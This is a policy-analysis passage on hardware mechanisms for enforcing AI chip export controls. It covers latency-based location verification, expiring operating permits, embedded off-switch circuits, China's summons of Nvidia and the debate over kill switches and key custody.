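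If the one-year limit from March survives and the president signs the bill before the end of December, Commerce will have until late December 2027 to impose the requirement. Until Commerce acts, exporters can keep shipping chips without any such mechanism.

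## Designs for AI chips that could be disabled later

Officials cannot collect several hundred thousand AI chips from unknown addresses in China, so some researchers want companies to build controls into chips before selling them. One proposal would have a chip show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers at known places. Another would require each chip to get a new digital permit every few weeks, and the chip would slow down or stop without one. A third would put thousands of small switches into the chip's circuit. Nvidia has started using a form of the location check, but the other two designs still seem to be mainly proposals.

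All three rely on cryptographic signatures. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to calculate a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine, but cannot use that key to sign anything. Each advanced AI chip contains its own private key, so it can prove its identity by signing a message, a process engineers call attestation.

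### How a delay limits a chip's distance

Suppose a data centre in Kuala Lumpur has bought 10,000 H100s and BIS wants to know whether they are still there. A server in Singapore, at an address BIS has confirmed, sends one of the chips a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. The number is different every time, so a smuggler cannot reuse an old answer.

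Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. It could still be in Singapore or Jakarta instead of Kuala Lumpur.

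Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light travels through fibre. A cautious regulator would therefore assume that a signal with a 10-millisecond round trip could have travelled up to 1,500 km each way.

Checking that a chip is still in Malaysia is fairly easy because Malaysia is a long way from China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about a millisecond to show that it was still in Vietnam. Ordinary network delays could use up much of that time.

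Regulators can narrow down a chip's location by having several servers send it requests, since it must be close enough to each server to reply as quickly as it does. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

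An owner can add delay to a chip's answers but cannot easily remove it. Adding delay makes the chip look further away, which may hide its position but cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia. A smuggler would need an unusually fast connection or control of one of the servers to do that. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends placing many servers near countries with a high risk of diversion and keeping a central register of where each chip should be.

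The check also works only once someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. If dealers divert a crate of chips on the way to Kuala Lumpur, those chips will not respond, but neither will properly delivered chips that are still in their boxes. BIS would learn that something was wrong only after the chips had failed to respond for longer than delivery and installation normally take.

### What location checks would cost and achieve

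Location verification looks cheap compared with the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a similar figure for developing the software alone and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. If the network checked a million chips, the higher figure would come to $12.50 per chip per year. Avellar and Grunewald also report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s.

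The most cautious assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares tracking methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It favours timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up anything suspicious, over video inspections, inventory software and asking owners to mail in their chips. Inspections become expensive as the number of chips grows, while a server can query more chips at little extra cost.

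CSET expects such a system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and to help mainly by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high, though they agree that any single method can be evaded. CSET seems about right to call the results leads, since a chip's failure to answer does not show where it is.

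CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first, so that BIS could see which worked before requiring any of them. It would also make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise Nvidia, the first buyer and a later dealer might each assume that another would report a missing chip. CSET wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the servers, because a manufacturer might be reluctant to find smugglers among its own customers.

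Avellar and Grunewald also suggest temporarily recalling a few chips to check that the owner still has them. BIS would choose chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to the nearest US embassy or a similar office, which would examine and return them. If the data centre in Kuala Lumpur had secretly sold 2,000 of its 10,000 chips, a request for 20 would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Removing a few chips should not disrupt a data centre much, since it already has to replace faulty ones. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, operators physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

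The location check could work on many chips that customers already have, but Nvidia would need to send out new firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. The communication hardware is already in place. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel and has designed several of these mechanisms, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think it "would be that much work for them to do". New chips could ship with the firmware installed and would not need extra circuits, although better protection for their private keys would make their answers more trustworthy.

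But the owner has to install the firmware. A company that wants to buy more Nvidia chips, or to keep its warranty, has a reason to do so, while the owner of smuggled chips in Shenzhen does not.

### Permits that run out

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was one of the earliest detailed proposals for a way to stop a chip from working, which a location check does not do. It describes "operating licenses", digital permits that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically, much as companies renew the keys for some paid software. The approach is called "offline licensing" because an owner could load a permit without connecting the chip to the internet.

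Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out how firmware alone could disable an AI chip after sale. The design depends on secure boot, in which a protected component prevents the chip from starting unless its firmware has the manufacturer's signature. A counter that can only go up records the oldest firmware version the chip will accept, so the owner cannot go back to a version without the permit check.

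A permit in Petrie's design is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the chip's identity number, the permit's own number and an allowance of computing. After starting, the chip looks for a permit it has not used. It checks that the permit is for this chip, that its number is higher than any the chip has accepted before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the signature is genuine. The chip then records the permit number and starts work, reducing the allowance as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another permit. If there isn't one, it does no more calculations.

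Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The example permit allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the permit would last a little under a week. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions the option of letting the chip continue at reduced speed when the permit ends.

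The regulator disables a chip by declining to sign its next permit, just as a machine-tool manufacturer can withhold the code for a lathe that someone has moved. In Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its current allowance when someone switches it off, so moving it also disables it until it gets a new permit. A power cut would do the same, so a data centre would want spare permits, which would also be useful to a smuggler. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more permits, they ask for signed proof from the chips that the owner has used its earlier ones.

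### How much computing a diverted batch would yield

Suppose smugglers divert 10,000 new H100s, each with one unused permit for 90 days of running time. Meta got about 400 trillion operations per second from each H100 when it trained its Llama 3 models. At that rate, each chip could perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) before it stopped, and the whole batch about 3.1 × 10^25. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 to train its largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024. The smugglers' customer could therefore do about four-fifths of the computation needed to train a similar model.

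Without permits, the same chips could do about twelve times as much computing in three years as they could under a 90-day permit. The permit would therefore remove more than nine-tenths of the computing the buyer hoped for, and presumably most of what the buyer would pay. In 90 days, smugglers with only 1,000 chips could do about 8 percent of the computing that Meta used.

With weekly permits, the 10,000 chips would perform only about 2.4 × 10^24 operations before stopping, or 6 percent of Meta's total. But an honest owner of that many chips would need 520,000 permits a year instead of about 40,000. Software could request and load most of them, but a fault in that software or at the regulator would stop the chips within a week.

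Petrie's permits measure running time and have no calendar date, so a smuggler could store the chips for six months without losing any of the allowance. A fixed expiry date would prevent this, but then the chip would need a clock that its owner could not reset.

The estimate also assumes that the regulator learns of the diversion before the first permit runs out. Smugglers with a convincing front company could keep applying for permits for chips that had already left the country, much as the man in Dnipro registered more than 1,000 Starlink terminals for Russia. The regulator would need inspections or a location check to catch them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes combining permits with location checks, so that new chips would have to keep proving their location to work.

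### Adding permits to chips already sold

Petrie thought in 2024 that firmware with offline licensing might reach new chips and some existing ones within a year. Petrie estimated that a working demonstration would take three months and a more robust version six. Nvidia's public documents indicate that the H100 has two of the features the design needs, secure start-up and the ability to block older firmware. The design also requires the chip to record which licenses it has used, and Petrie could not tell whether the H100 had enough protected memory for this.

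A government could order owners within its jurisdiction to install the update. For owners elsewhere, Petrie suggests that BIS could make installation a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases, and that manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would not work on someone who already has smuggled chips and gets them repaired in a Shenzhen workshop. But if the data centre in Kuala Lumpur installed the update and sold its chips to a smuggler a year later, the chips would still check for a permit.

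Manufacturers would also need a reason to write the firmware. CNAS recommended promising them access to export markets if they added approved security features, an incentive that would not cost the government any money. Petrie thought Nvidia might cooperate if the mechanism let it sell chips to customers it could not otherwise supply.

Nvidia has used software to limit its chips before, making some graphics cards slow down in 2021 when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Petrie considers a permit check probably simpler because it does not have to recognise what a chip is doing. However, Nvidia soon mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit from one of the cards. Petrie's design has a similar weakness. If the manufacturer signs a faulty version of the firmware, owners who have it can keep using it by not installing the correction.

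Firmware alone also gives limited protection against an owner who can physically tamper with the chip. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. They could start with chips that show visible signs of tampering, which would be useful if inspectors visited occasionally, and later make tampering much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic. One expert interviewed for it thought that security researchers had broken every secure hardware module they had obtained.

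### What companies have built since 2024

Most of the visible progress since 2024 has been in locating chips. Nvidia has released its Fleet Intelligence software but opposes building kill switches into its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of the field, describes hardware enforcement as still largely theoretical. A company could have built a prototype without announcing it.

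Intel has sold server processors with features that stayed off until the customer bought a licence, which shows that a manufacturer can control parts of a chip after selling it. But Intel's customers could still use the rest of the processor without the licence, and few of them would spend millions of dollars trying to get round the restriction.

### Switches built into the circuit

Petrie's firmware design has one central permit check, so an attacker who defeats that check unlocks the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of separate checks in each new chip. Each check would be a small circuit, called a security block, that would also do an essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data between parts of the chip.

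Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on, so it does nothing useful at first. It generates a random number, and the owner sends the numbers from all the blocks to the permit issuer, who signs and returns a permit for each one. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit, then adds the permitted amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for every operation and stops working when the allowance reaches zero. If enough blocks stop, the chip's calculations are wrong.

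Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch" because it takes effect when approval stops arriving, even if the chip has no internet connection. A thief could not use the public key to create permits, because the key can only check them.

The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, the switches that make up a chip. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. But much of the cost would come from fitting the blocks into an already crowded design and testing them, and a faulty block could stop an honest customer's chip.

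Customers who keep their data centres disconnected for security, such as banks or defence companies, might not like a chip that regularly produces random-looking numbers that have to leave the building. The files would be tiny. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per request, which would cover roughly 600 blocks at 16 bytes per number. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send about 160 kilobytes.

Petrie aims to stop even attackers with a secret budget of $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips at once. A government working openly on chips in its own laboratories would be harder to stop. The paper does not report a working prototype, so nobody has tested whether the blocks would resist either attacker.

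No firmware update can add these circuits to an existing chip, so an owner could only decide whether to buy a chip that had them. Nvidia and other designers would need to include them in a future generation, which normally takes years. Older chips would remain in use, but their share of total computing power would shrink. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, the chips sold before the change would provide about 8 percent of the total three years later. In China, where new chips are harder to get, the older chips' share would probably fall more slowly.

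Other researchers have moved towards less drastic controls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie wrote with three co-authors, proposes a separate "guarantee processor" that would check whether a chip's work followed agreed rules. They suggest investigating whether a processor on existing chips could do this after a firmware update. They also suggest seals and cameras to reveal tampering with chips already in data centres. According to the April 2026 review, nobody has yet published figures on how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip down if all the chip's data had to pass through it.

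In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* proposed slowing a chip instead of stopping it. It argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats, partly because other people may be using the same system. A cloud company might have one forbidden client and 50 legitimate ones, and switching off the chips would cut off the legitimate clients too. But a smuggler could still use slowed chips. At a tenth of their normal speed, the diverted batch of 10,000 H100s would do as much work as 1,000 normal ones.

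### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" security risks in its H20 chip. The United States had agreed weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume selling the chip in China. The regulator cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data. It claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

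Nvidia denied to the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that its chips had backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

The regulator did not publish any evidence that the H20 had such a feature. It may have been referring to research like the CNAS report. According to that report, existing chips already had many of the features a permit system would need, but this does not mean that Nvidia could switch them off. The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, so even a proposal can make a customer suspicious of chips without the feature.

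In August 2025, Bloomberg and other outlets reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20. This is some evidence that off-switches would cost American companies sales. However, China also wanted its companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic manufacturers, and might have discouraged H20 purchases anyway.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

A few days after the summons, Nvidia argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". An attacker who learned how to use it might disable many chips at once, including some in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems. The company compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake, and contrasted it with phone features such as remote wiping, which owners can choose to use.

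Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting officials read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the public did not trust it. The best-known flaw let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The example supports Nvidia's warning about lost trust, but it is better evidence that users will get around a control than that hackers will take it over.

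The danger also depends on the kind of switch. If a chip obeys a shutdown command, someone who steals the key can turn the chip off. If a chip instead needs expiring permits to run, someone who steals the signing key can issue more permits and keep smuggled chips running, but cannot immediately stop anyone's chip. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or prevent the regulator from issuing permits until the current ones ran out.

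If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would not unlock all of them. Permits should also last long enough for people to repair a network or deliver new permits by hand. A 90-day permit would protect a hospital or cloud company much better than a one-day permit, but it would also give a smuggler the same extra time to use the chips.

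CNAS rejects the comparison with a secret back door. The customer would know about the permits in advance, and the regulator would not need to see the customer's data. CNAS would mainly use the controls on data-centre AI chips, which makes Nvidia's examples of scanners and game consoles less relevant. Nvidia's objection to central control is harder to answer, because thousands of companies would depend on one organisation to keep issuing permits, even if everyone knew about the system.

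### Who would hold the keys

A foreign government might worry more about the United States than about hackers. If BIS signed the permits, Washington could threaten to shut down a country's AI data centres during a trade dispute. According to the April 2026 review, many states would reject a system that gave another country this kind of influence. Ukraine's trouble with Starshield in October 2026 has probably made them more wary.

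Petrie suggests requiring approval from perhaps two-thirds of a group of regulators to issue a permit. Suppose the United States, the buyer's government and a neutral country each held a key, and any two could approve a permit. The United States could not stop the chips alone, which would reassure the buyer. But if the buyer's government was protecting a smuggler, it would need to persuade only the neutral country to keep the chips running. Giving the United States a veto would prevent this, but the buyer would again have to worry that the United States could stop the chips alone.

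Some owners might want their chips to have an off switch. A company that feared theft could ask for permits that expire quickly, and a government might want chips on its territory to stop working after an invasion. TSMC would presumably want the same for the ASML machines in Taiwan, which can reportedly be shut off.

### Whether verification is a kill switch

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that critics confuse location checks with off-switches. A location check, in which a server times a chip's answer, cannot stop the chip. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area.

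The Center for AI Safety describes this clause as an explicit ban on kill switches, but that overstates the wording it quotes. A law that does not require a feature may still let a manufacturer add it voluntarily. The clause does address Nvidia's main complaint about the bill, because Nvidia could comply without giving anyone a way to turn off its chips.

Critics could still object that a location check makes an off-switch easier to add later. Both designs use the chip's private key and protected firmware, and a register of chip owners would help with both. After a major smuggling scandal, a government that had spent years tracking chips might want to require permits. But it would need new firmware, and owners who had accepted the location check could refuse to install it.

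Some critics doubt that tracking would work at all. In 2025 an article in Tech Policy Press called it "a mirage and a risk" and argued that the bill did not reflect how companies build, deploy and move chips. Large data centres often keep their chips behind several layers of network security, and chips can change hands many times. Nvidia has since decided to make some foreign cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence, which weakens this objection for cooperative customers.
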